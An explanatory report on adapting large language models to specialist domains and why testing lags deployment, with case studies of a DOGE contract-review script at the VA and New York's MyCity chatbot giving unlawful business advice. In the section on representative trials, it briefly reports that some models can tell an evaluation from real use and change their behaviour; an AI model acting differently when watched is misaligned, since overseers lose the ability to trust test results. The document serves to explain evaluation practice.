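# Fast adaptation of large language models to new domains: reliability and safety gaps when deployment outpaces testing

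## How a general model is adapted to a domain, and what testing the result requires

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train such models for general use. Other organisations then turn them into tools for a domain, which is a field of use with its own vocabulary, tasks, users and consequences of error, such as emergency medicine or housing law. Adaptation is any step in that conversion. A developer can write instructions for the model, give it documents to consult, or train it a little further on examples from the field. Each of these can take hours or days. Testing whether the result is reliable and safe in its new setting takes much longer, and organisations often do it after release or not at all.

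The gap between deployment and testing matters even when nobody intends harm. A hospital or city government usually adapts a model that its maker has already tested, but only some of the test results still hold after adaptation. How many depends on what the adaptation changed and how much the new users and their questions differ from those in the original tests.

### What the starting model has already learned

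A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies a numerical form of the input. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The resulting model can continue a medical article or a contract, but it does not reliably respond to a question by either answering or declining it.

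Developers then train the model again on example conversations and on judgments about which of two answers is better. This stage includes safety training, in which some of the examples are harmful requests and the preferred answer is a refusal. A model's tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of anatomy. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly look to work after pretraining for gains in ability as well.

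The starting model for adaptation is the released, safety-trained model. Many papers call it the "base model", which can be confusing. Thinking Machines, an American company that sells fine-tuning as a service, reserves "base" in its price list, *Models & Pricing*, for models that have only been pretrained.

According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage. An organisation that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines gets the safety training but must supply the filters and monitoring itself.

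### Prompting

Prompting adapts a model through written instructions, without changing its weights. The developer writes a block of text ("You answer questions about parking permits; if the question concerns a fine, give the telephone number of the appeals office"), and software places it before every user's question. A first version takes minutes or hours.

Providers charge by the token, so instructions sent with a question add to the cost of every use. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a million input tokens at $0.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. Sending a 2,000-token instruction sheet with each of 10,000 questions would therefore cost $4 with Luna and $200 with Astra, or roughly a tenth of that where the provider can reuse a stored copy of the repeated text.

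A developer can check a prompt immediately by typing in twenty questions and reading the answers. This catches the wrong tone, ignored instructions and gross mistakes, but will rarely catch a fault that appears once in several hundred conversations. The model is also not guaranteed to follow the instructions, because it weighs them along with whatever the user writes. A prompt adds no knowledge beyond the facts the developer puts in it.

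### Retrieval

Retrieval supplies facts the model lacks. Software splits a document collection into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers using those passages, without any change to its weights.

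Retrieval is also cheap. OpenAI charges $0.02 per million tokens for its smaller embedding model, so indexing five million tokens of manuals costs ten cents. Its ready-made file search costs $2.50 per 1,000 searches, plus $0.10 per gigabyte per day after the first free gigabyte, and the retrieved passages add to the input charges. With clean documents, a working version takes an afternoon. Scanned, outdated or contradictory documents take longer, and someone who knows the field needs to sort them out.

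A quick way to check the search is to write fifty questions whose source passages the developer already knows and count how often it returns the right one. Even with the right passage, the model may drop an exception, merge two rules, or invent a detail to fill a gap. Hallucination is the usual word for fluent output that states something false or absent from the source, and finding it requires comparing answers with documents line by line.

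### Fine-tuning and the LoRA update

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer collects pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the sum of the log-probabilities of the output tokens, each given the input and the tokens before it. The sum covers only the domain examples, so unless the developer adds examples of refusal, the objective includes no reward for preserving the behaviour learned in safety training, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken that behaviour.

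Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the cheaper method that most small developers now use, low-rank adaptation. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough for two thin matrices to express. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number that the developer picks. W stays frozen, and training adjusts only A and B. The constant α sets the strength of the update. B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero as well, and on the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the starting model. After training, the developer can add the update into W, and the model then runs at its old speed.

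A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, so training adjusts 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original count. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) attached rank-16 adapters to three models of 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights and trained 3.4 to 6.4 million weights in each, between 0.24% and 0.41% of the total. This share is lower than 0.8% because the adapters covered only some of the matrices. The hardware included a consumer graphics card, and the training sets held 9,502 examples for medicine and 15,000 each for law and finance.

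The 0.8% figure measures the resources needed for training, but it is a poor guide to how much behaviour can change. The product BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so adding it to W can alter all 16.8 million entries. This can change the answer to any prompt, including prompts unlike any in the training examples.

Training has become a short step in adapting a model. The industry consortium MLCommons runs a regular speed contest that includes a LoRA job on Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-weight model from 2023. As Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reproducing AMD MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission Result*, the model trains on US government research reports until its summaries reach a set score. In June 2026 Fujitsu reported about 30 minutes in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), half its earlier time. For machines with eight graphics processors,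 the table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark No Competition in Sight* lists times from 5.6 to 28.6 minutes, depending on the chip, and NVIDIA finished in 24 seconds with 512 processors. The contest organisers had already prepared the data, whereas an ordinary developer will spend days collecting and cleaning examples before training.

Fine-tuning has also become cheap. Three passes over Paramkusham's medical set, with at most 512 tokens per example, use at most 14.6 million tokens. At the prices Thinking Machines listed in the second half of 2026, training on that many tokens costs about $6 with Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights, and about $467 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion. At OpenAI's rate for GPT-4.1, it would cost $365, but OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. New customers can no longer join, and existing ones cannot start new jobs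 from 6 January 2027.

Storage hardly limits the number of adapted models either. GPT-3's weights fill 350 gigabytes, but Hu and colleagues shrank an adapter for it to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions take 354 gigabytes, instead of 35 terabytes for full copies. People had made hundreds of thousands of adapters by 2023, when *S-LoRA* introduced a system for running thousands of them at once.

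Developers have two quick ways to check whether a model is learning the domain data. They can hold back some examples from training and measure how well the model predicts them, and they can read sample answers while training is still running. Thinking Machines added the second option to its Tinker service in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Neither check covers anything outside the domain data unless the developer chooses to test it.

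### Distribution shift

All three routes face the same difficulty, because the public's inputs differ from those used in testing. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in training or testing and those it receives in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, divide it into two types, where X is the input and Y is the correct output. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the right answer to any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes.

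Suppose a bank tests its assistant on neatly worded questions from its help pages, and a customer types "machine ate card help". The wording is different but the right answer is the same, so this is covariate shift. If the bank then cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the same question about refunds has a new answer, which is concept shift. Retrieval handles the refund change fairly well if someone replaces the document. A fine-tuned model may keep giving the old answer until someone retrains it.

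Distribution shift makes test scores especially unreliable. A score is an average over n examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the tool's answer, yᵢ is the correct answer and L is the penalty for the difference between them. As n grows, this average approaches the tool's true error in use only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the cases the tool meets in use. If they don't, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the test distribution.

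### Three questions a test can answer

It helps to keep apart three things that people mean when they say that a tool "passed its tests".

One question testing must answer is whether the tool is accurate on the task. The developer needs cases with known answers, and in medicine or law an expert has to write or check those answers. The common shortcut is to split one dataset at random and test on the part left out of training. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that both parts can contain the same accidental clues, so a model can score well by exploiting them without having the skill being tested.

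Testers also need to check whether the tool still refuses the requests it should. They send it a list of harmful requests and count the share it declines, called the refusal rate, and the share it answers, called the harmful-compliance rate. Paramkusham used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and software can run a list of that size with little human effort. Public lists are general, so someone who knows the trade has to add requests specific to it, such as asking a letting agent's tool to rank applicants by ethnicity. Refusing too much is also a fault, because a nurse treating an overdose needs a hospital tool that will discuss overdoses.

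The last thing to test is whether the tool works when its real users use it. They leave out important details, misread hedged answers, or trust confident ones too much. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its readings had matched specialists' well on past images, which is evidence for that one task. Using it to guide referrals in a particular clinic requires separate evidence that it works with that clinic's patients and image quality. Studies of this kind have to recruit people and observe them working, which takes weeks or months.

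A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the others, because exam-style cases, harmful requests and ordinary people's problems have little in common. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, includes showing before deployment that a system is valid and reliable. An organisation's binding duties depend on whether it developed the system or only uses it.

### Why a clean test has to be long

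Small tests give imprecise estimates even of plain accuracy. Paramkusham ran one bias test on its first 100 items and put the margin of error at about ten percentage points either way, which is larger than any change the adaptation had produced. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so narrowing it to one point takes about 10,000 items.

Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If a tool fails on a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher failure rate would make n clean trials even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 100 clean trials, the upper bound is still about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 uses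 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

That bound assumes the test produces no failures. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. Even a tool with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Running 3,000 prompts costs little, but judging the answers is slow. If an expert needs five minutes for each, the job takes 250 hours, more than six working weeks, for a model that may have taken half an hour to train. Many developers use a second language model to grade the answers much faster, but then someone has to measure how many failures the grader misses. If it catches four failures in five, the test needs 3,750 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same conclusion. Some tools can meet a less strict standard. Where a competent person rewrites each draft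 anyway, a failure rate below 2% may be enough, and 150 trials without a failure support that.

The rule also assumes two conditions that real tests seldom meet. One is that trials are independent, meaning that, for a given overall failure rate, the outcome of one trial doesn't change the chance that another fails. If a test rewords each of thirty questions a hundred times, it has 3,000 prompts, but when the rewordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, they provide little more information than thirty trials, and the bound is nearer 10% than 0.1%. Several questions about the same faulty document have the same problem.

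Trials are representative when they arise the way real uses do, in the same proportions. Questions invented by developers do not qualify, and neither do lists of harmful requests that testers choose for their difficulty. Such a list can expose a weakness but cannot show how often it will appear in daily use. An average can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If 1% of users write in Somali, a representative sample of 3,000 questions contains about thirty of theirs, and even with no failures among those thirty, the true failure rate for Somali questions could still be 10%. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response. For such a model, even a perfect sample of real questions may not be representative if something about the test reveals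 that it is a test.

### Counting the combinations

The calculation so far covers one tool at one time. An organisation that uses each of five models in ten domains and updates each tool four times a year has 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 versions to test each year. At 3,000 trials per version, that is 600,000 trials. If an expert spends five minutes on each answer, the testing takes 50,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 25 people.

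Nobody tests like this, and some shortcuts are reasonable. One test set for housing law can serve all five models, and correcting a telephone number in a prompt does not require 3,000 new trials. But every shortcut relies on some earlier result still holding. When the weights change, that is doubtful enough that Paramkusham recommends measuring again after every adaptation.

Organisations have to make some updates because providers retire models. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down sixteen months later, on 11 December 2026. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on a single day in June 2026. Retirement affects fine-tuned models most, because an adapter is a correction to one particular set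 of weights. When OpenAI withdraws a model, the versions that customers fine-tuned from it stop working too. OpenAI presents the notice period as time to evaluate the replacement and test how applications behave with it. Six months is ample for the 250 hours of grading that one tool needs, but an organisation with ten tools on the retiring model needs 2,500 hours in the same period, which is full-time work for two or three experts.

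## A contract-review script written in days at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Prompting is the simplest way to adapt a model. In March 2025, an engineer named Sahil Lavingia used it to pick out contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) might cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for former members of the military, and pays private companies for work ranging from nursing-home care to landscaping. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained Lavingia's code, his prompts and some of the results, and published its findings in June 2025.

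Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience in software and none in health care or government. He started on 17 March, when more than half of the 30 days had gone. He told ProPublica that he finished a first version of the script the next day, using AI to help write the code. He spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

There was a reasonable case for automating some of this work. In *DOGE Days*, his diary of the job, Lavingia puts the number of active contracts at over 90,000, while the department's figure is 76,000. If a contracting officer needs twenty minutes to read and judge a contract, 90,000 contracts take 30,000 hours, or a month's work for nearly 190 people. Lavingia's script extracted the text from each contract file, sent it to a language model and put the contracts that the model flagged as "munchable" into a spreadsheet for VA staff.

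### What the model received

The script sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. In a government contract, that opening text contains little more than summary information. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA had already signed a contract for it. Other OpenAI models accepted more than 50 times as much text.

The script ran each contract through the model twice, first to extract ten details, including the contract number, vendor and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable". The model was instructed to write "Not found" for any missing detail. The prompts' wording appears in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis.

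The main criterion was distance from the patient. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was "necessary consultants" whose work VA employees could not take over. Contracts at both levels were safe. Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, and so was any service that VA employees could easily provide. Several lists followed these rules. One exempted 17 kinds of audit and inspection, another named more than twenty "soft services" to cut, and a third gave ten kinds of work, from call centres to event planning, that the department could supposedly bring in-house.

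The prompt left most of the important terms undefined. It had no definition of a necessary consultant or a "core" benefit. Its examples of direct patient care included the maintenance of "critical" medical equipment, but it gave no way to tell which equipment was critical. The model was supposed to judge whether maintenance prices looked reasonable, but the prompt included no prices for comparison. The list of soft services included "Non-Performing/Non-Essential Contracts", which is circular because the review was meant to identify non-essential contracts.

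Some instructions also conflicted. The prompt marked healthcare technology management as "munchable", but hospitals use that term for looking after medical equipment, which another part of the prompt protected.

### What came back

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Nearly every justification contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and in about a third of cases the stated reason was that VA employees could do the work. Several of the flagged contracts provided internet service to VA offices, and another covered a core part of the department's purchasing system.

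The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those valuations alone add up to about $37 billion.

In one case, the first pass returned "Not found" for every field, and the second pass flagged the contract anyway. The justification was that nothing showed the contract involved clinical support, so it was presumably administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves. Its text described the lifts as critical safety devices.

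ProPublica showed the code and the flagged contracts to half a dozen specialists in AI and procurement, all of whom called the script flawed. ProPublica did not publish an error rate for the 2,000 flags, so the examples show what kinds of mistakes the script made but not how common most of them were.

### Which faults belonged to the model

The model itself caused some of the errors. It sometimes returned an irrelevant number from the page as the contract's value. It also flagged many audit and compliance contracts that the prompt had explicitly exempted. For one of these contracts, the model wrote that the service was essential to accurate medical records and billing, then classed it as a soft service and flagged the contract.

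Other errors would have occurred even if the model had read every file perfectly. Some of the files were outdated versions of contracts, so a model could copy the value correctly and still return the wrong figure. The rule itself caused the errors on internet contracts. An internet connection is several steps removed from a bedside nurse, so a model that applies the rule as written will flag it, and would also flag a hospital's electricity supply.

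The test of whether employees could do the work had a similar defect. The model labeled more than 500 contracts "munchable" on the ground that the department could easily bring the work in-house, but the department had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut around 80,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged to ProPublica that some of this work might be better left to contractors, and mentioned the freeze himself. The prompt did not mention the freeze or specify which contracts federal law requires.

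Both the model and the prompt contributed to the problem in the ceiling-lift case. The model guessed when it had no information, which a better model might not have done. But the prompt didn't include an option for "not enough information to decide", and a developer who leaves that out should expect guesses.

A stronger model that could read the whole contract would have avoided the truncation and probably most of the misread figures, but it would still have lacked a definition of "necessary". The published evidence supports the conclusion that this prompt was unfit for the job and that a modest test would have revealed it. It is not enough to support the broader claim of Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury Department under President Obama and told ProPublica that AI was "absolutely the wrong tool" for the job.

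### A test that would have caught the errors

The prompt shows signs of informal testing. One section lists clarifications "based on past analysis errors", and every one of them makes the script flag more contracts. Lavingia said someone at DOGE had probably looked at an earlier run and found it not aggressive enough. Revising a prompt after reviewing its mistakes is common, but these revisions corrected only for contracts the script had missed. Repeating this without checking for wrongly flagged contracts will push the script towards flagging everything.

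A labelled test set can count both the contracts the script wrongly flagged and those it wrongly passed over. The department could have built one from 100 contracts that the script flagged and 100 that it passed over. A random sample of 200 would have been less useful, because it would have included only four or five flagged contracts if the script had run on all 90,000. Procurement staff would have received the contracts in mixed order without the model's verdicts, read each one in full and marked it "keep", "could end" or "cannot tell". With two readers per contract and twenty minutes per reading, the labelling would have taken about 133 hours, or less than four working days for five people.

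Comparing two experienced officers' answers would give the first result, before anyone looked at the model's. If the officers often disagree about whether a service could easily move in-house, the criterion is too vague, and someone has to rewrite it before measuring how well a model applies it.

Comparing the labels with the model's classifications would then give a rough error rate. If the officers wanted to keep 30 of the 100 flagged contracts, the estimate would be 30%, plus or minus nine percentage points. That is too imprecise to guide small changes to the prompt, but precise enough to decide whether to send the list to anyone. The officers would also know about the hiring freeze.

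An even smaller check would test the effect of truncation. The same officers could try to decide on twenty other contracts, each cut off at 10,000 characters. At five minutes per contract, this would take under two hours. If people who know the department cannot decide from the opening pages, there is no reason to expect a model to do so.

Checking the contract values did not require experts. Sorting the spreadsheet by value would have put some 1,100 identical entries of $34 million next to one another. ProPublica's specialists pointed out that the script did not need to extract these values, because public databases such as USASpending already hold them.

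All of this would have taken longer than writing the script, but there were enough days left before the deadline to do it.

### The replies, and the review by staff

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed a lack of time and proper tools, said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values, and maintained that no contract ended without human review. He said he gave employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top and that others made the decisions.

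The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". In a fuller statement to ProPublica, he described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by career specialists, senior leaders and contracting officials.

If that review was thorough, the script's errors mainly wasted staff time. Reviewing 2,000 contracts at twenty minutes each takes about 670 hours, which a large department can spare. But there is good evidence that reviewers in the same campaign had much less time. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later documented the pressure. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), officials received 1,049 contract actions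 on 21 February 2025 and had less than 11 hours to review them, obtain approvals and report back. Some offices missed the deadline, and the director of the department's Category Management Support Office told investigators that senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

These episodes make it hard to assume that a flagged contract got a careful second reading, though they happened before Lavingia arrived and are not evidence of how staff handled his list. The inspector general also counted at least 47 orders between February and June to justify, end, pause or reinstate contracts. Lavingia's whole time at the department fell within that period.

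### What happened to the contracts

The script cannot have caused the 585 contract cancellations that VA (2025) announced on 5 March, almost two weeks before Lavingia started. These may make up most of the "nearly 600" cancelled contracts that officials reported later.

GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* describes how ProPublica's reporters looked up flagged contracts on public contracting websites and then tried to reach people who knew the work. They identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in research into cancer treatments, another was for analysing blood samples, and a third was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. This overlap does not show that the department would have kept those contracts without the script.

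Congress could not get a reliable count either. The department sent a list of more than 445 cancelled contracts in May 2025. House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats objected in *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts* that at least 80 of them had ended under the previous administration. Democratic staff on the Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King then asked the inspector general to investigate. ProPublica reported that, in their request, they said the AI tool added to their unease about the process.

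The inspector general's report, which appeared in September 2026, covered 2,210 contract actions, a term that includes individual orders under a larger contract (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The department had terminated 435 of them, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775. The department had at first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). Despite the haste, the terminations generally complied with the rules (Heckman, 2026, *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*).

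These figures set a rough upper limit on the script's effect. Even if all 435 terminated contracts were on Lavingia's list, more than three quarters of the 2,000 flagged contracts were not terminated, though some may have lapsed without renewal. That is consistent with the claim that people rejected many of the flags, but equally consistent with staff having ignored the list. Bureaucracy Times' detailed account of the investigation does not mention the script.

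The investigation also weakens the assurance that staff would catch wrong values. In May 2025 the department told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when the true figure was just over $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes the inflated totals to a tracking dashboard's miscalculations and to officials unfamiliar with contracting terms, not to the language model. But the figures reached Congress after the department's own checks. The department sent a corrected list in April 2026, which the inspector general did not audit.

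Whether the cancellations harmed veterans remains in dispute. Kasperowicz said they would not affect care, benefits or services. Benjamin Ambrose's job had been to fix errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. At a forum that lawmakers held in June 2025, he said that the end of his contract left nobody to do the work. It is not public whether the script had flagged that contract.

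Lavingia put the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, in late March and invited others to use and improve it. He deployed a more finished version inside the VA's cloud before DOGE dismissed him on 9 May. The department declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using the tool.

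## New York City's MyCity business chatbot

Retrieval should make a model more reliable than a prompt alone, because the model can look facts up instead of recalling them. New York City relied on retrieval when it launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring all city services together. The city took the chatbot down in February 2026.

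In its launch announcement, the NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Mayor Eric Adams said at the launch event that the open internet is full of misinformation, so the city would confine the bot to information it knew to be accurate, "to make sure people are getting the right answers" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023).

A chatbot that draws on accurate pages can still give wrong answers, because the pages may lack the rule that decides a question or the model may draw a false conclusion from them. The launch demonstration didn't test for either problem. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, asked the bot how to start a restaurant, and it listed the steps. Questions like that are easy for a retrieval system because the city has written whole pages to answer them.

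### The Markup's tests

In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit technology newsroom, asked the bot about rules for business owners and landlords. They published the results on 29 March as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*.

The bot said landlords do not have to accept tenants on rental assistance when asked about it, including Section 8 vouchers, which are federal subsidies that pay part of a low-income tenant's rent. But since 2008, the city has barred landlords from turning tenants away because of a lawful source of income, as Quartz noted. A minor exception covers small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives.

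The bot also told the reporters that a restaurant could refuse cash and that no city regulation required businesses to take it. The city council had passed a law requiring this in 2020 to protect customers without bank accounts.

When asked, the bot said an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, which New York's Department of Labor prohibits. Employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage, which is known as a tip credit. The New York City Bar Association's *Tipped Employees* gives the example of a restaurant that owes a worker $15 an hour, pays $10 in cash and counts $5 of tips towards the rest. The worker still keeps the tips, and the employer must make up any shortfall.

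The bot also made errors about notice of schedule changes and funeral prices, and the reporters found similar errors in other languages. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, tested the bot herself after hearing about the reporters' tests. It said that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that there was no limit on residential rents. In fact, a landlord cannot lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many apartments in the city are rent-stabilised.

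The bot's answers to the same question also varied. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members then asked separately, all ten got the wrong answer. If the bot had been wrong only half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a thousand, so the fault was persistent. Even so, a developer who tried the question only once might have seen the correct answer and missed the fault. When Quartz repeated the test, the bot answered correctly about vouchers but not about tips.

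None of this gives an overall error rate, because the reporters were looking for mistakes on consequential questions and most users may have asked easier ones.

### How the tips answer went wrong

The tips answer is especially useful because it includes the bot's reasoning, which Wilkins quotes in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC’s Disastrous AI Chatbot*. The bot began with two correct statements: employers must report the tips that employees declare to them, and an employee who receives $20 or more a month in tips must declare all of them. It concluded from these that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips". It cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting.

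The search step probably worked as designed. The question and the page were both about an employer, a worker and tips, so their embeddings would have been close. But close embeddings show only that two texts are about similar things. The page covered what employers have to report, while the question was about who owns the money. A duty to report tips doesn't give an employer any right to them.

At that point the model should have replied that the page did not settle the question, but it gave an answer that the page did not support. It may have confused taking tips with counting them towards wages, since discussions of the two use similar words, but this is a guess.

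The error in this answer is hard to catch because the source exists and concerns tips, and everything before "therefore" is true. An owner who followed the citation would have found the reporting rule much as the bot had described it. A reviewer who checks only that sources are real and that the facts match them would pass this answer. To catch the error, a reviewer has to check whether the passage implies the conclusion, which is easier with some knowledge of employment law.

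The errors on vouchers and cash could have had other causes. The rule may have been missing from the 2,000 pages, which could be fixed by adding a document. The search may have failed to find the right page, in which case the search needs repair. Or the model may have had the page and misread it, which is the only one of the three that is a fault in the model. A log of the retrieved passages would show which of these happened, but the published reports don't include one.

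### The same problem in legal research tools

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have had similar trouble, even with much better document collections. In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested several of these tools on about 200 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The chatbot's answer about tips meets both criteria. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general model without retrieval. Retrieval helped but left a lot of errors. Some of the questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates in everyday work may have been lower.

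Those products are now old. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools with ChatGPT, again on about 200 questions. All four were accurate on roughly 80% of the questions, compared with about 70% for lawyers working without AI. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so their results can't be used to measure how much the technology improved. The lawyers' score suggests that legal tools shouldn't be expected to be perfect, but a lawyer using one is much more likely than a café owner to notice a bad answer.

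### The case for releasing early

At a press conference on 2 April 2024, a reporter asked Adams why the bot was still online. "You can't stay in the lab forever," he replied, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2024). He argued that developers test a product as much as they can, then learn more from real use. He said the problems they find may be serious enough to justify taking the product down, or they may be fixable.

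This is the strongest argument for early release, and it is partly right, because real users ask things that developers would not think of. Without the bot, most owners with a question would have had to search through web pages or wait on hold. A spokesperson for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which built the bot, said it had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. She gave no figures, but if she was right, closing the bot would also have taken away a useful source of help.

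However, this argument applies only to faults that testers could not reasonably have found beforehand. The city had advertised the bot as a guide to avoiding violations and fines, so the rules it enforces against businesses were an obvious source of test questions. An employment lawyer and a housing lawyer could have written a hundred such questions in a day or two.

The city could have learned what people ask without launching the bot. At the launch event, the city's chief technology officer, Matt Fraser, said that more than 70% of calls to 311, its information line, were from people with questions. OTI could have run a sample of such questions through the bot and had specialists check the answers. It could also have given the bot to city staff who advise businesses before giving it to the public. These staff would have asked it real questions and been better able than the public to recognise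 a wrong answer.

It is unclear how much testing OTI did before launch. At a council hearing in October 2024, OTI's Alex Foard could not describe any and offered to ask the team (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). More than a year later, OTI gave city auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the auditors could not tell from it whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

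Learning from use also depends on someone noticing the errors. A landlord whom the bot tells that accepting vouchers is optional has no reason to complain. The people who exposed the bot's mistakes were mostly journalists and lawyers who already knew the law, though one business owner alerted the head of a restaurant association. Adams said he had passed The Markup's whole story to the team so they could fix the errors. This was a kind of improvement through use, but it relied on a newsroom to do the testing.

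### What the city fixed, restricted and disclaimed

The first visible change was to the warnings. The original page described the bot as trained to provide "official NYC Business information", and a small note said it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior* describes how, within days of the earlier report, the city labeled the bot a beta product more prominently and asked users to check answers against the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it replied that it could.

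Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the bot was still giving false answers on 3 April. It wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for refusing to cut off dreadlocks, and that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten if it told the customers.

A disclaimer is worth having, but it was a weak remedy here. The city had promised owners that they would no longer need to go from page to page, but the new warning sent them back to those pages. The bot often gave no links to check, and as the tips answer shows, following a link may not reveal the mistake.

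More importantly, the warning reached only the person using the chatbot. Staff would lose money if an owner followed its advice about tips, and a family would lose a home it was entitled to apply for if a landlord followed its advice about vouchers. These workers and families had not agreed to join a pilot and had probably never seen the page. Owners also risked penalties for breaking the law. No published case shows that anyone acted on a false answer, although such cases would be hard to find.

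Foard told the council that model upgrades in 2024 had reduced both errors and responses to questions the bot was not supposed to answer, but he had no figures. The Markup later found that some answers had improved and that the city seemed to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. Refusing a question is safer than giving false legal advice, but it makes the tool less useful. In March 2025 OTI nevertheless widened the bot's scope by adding 311 material on general city services.

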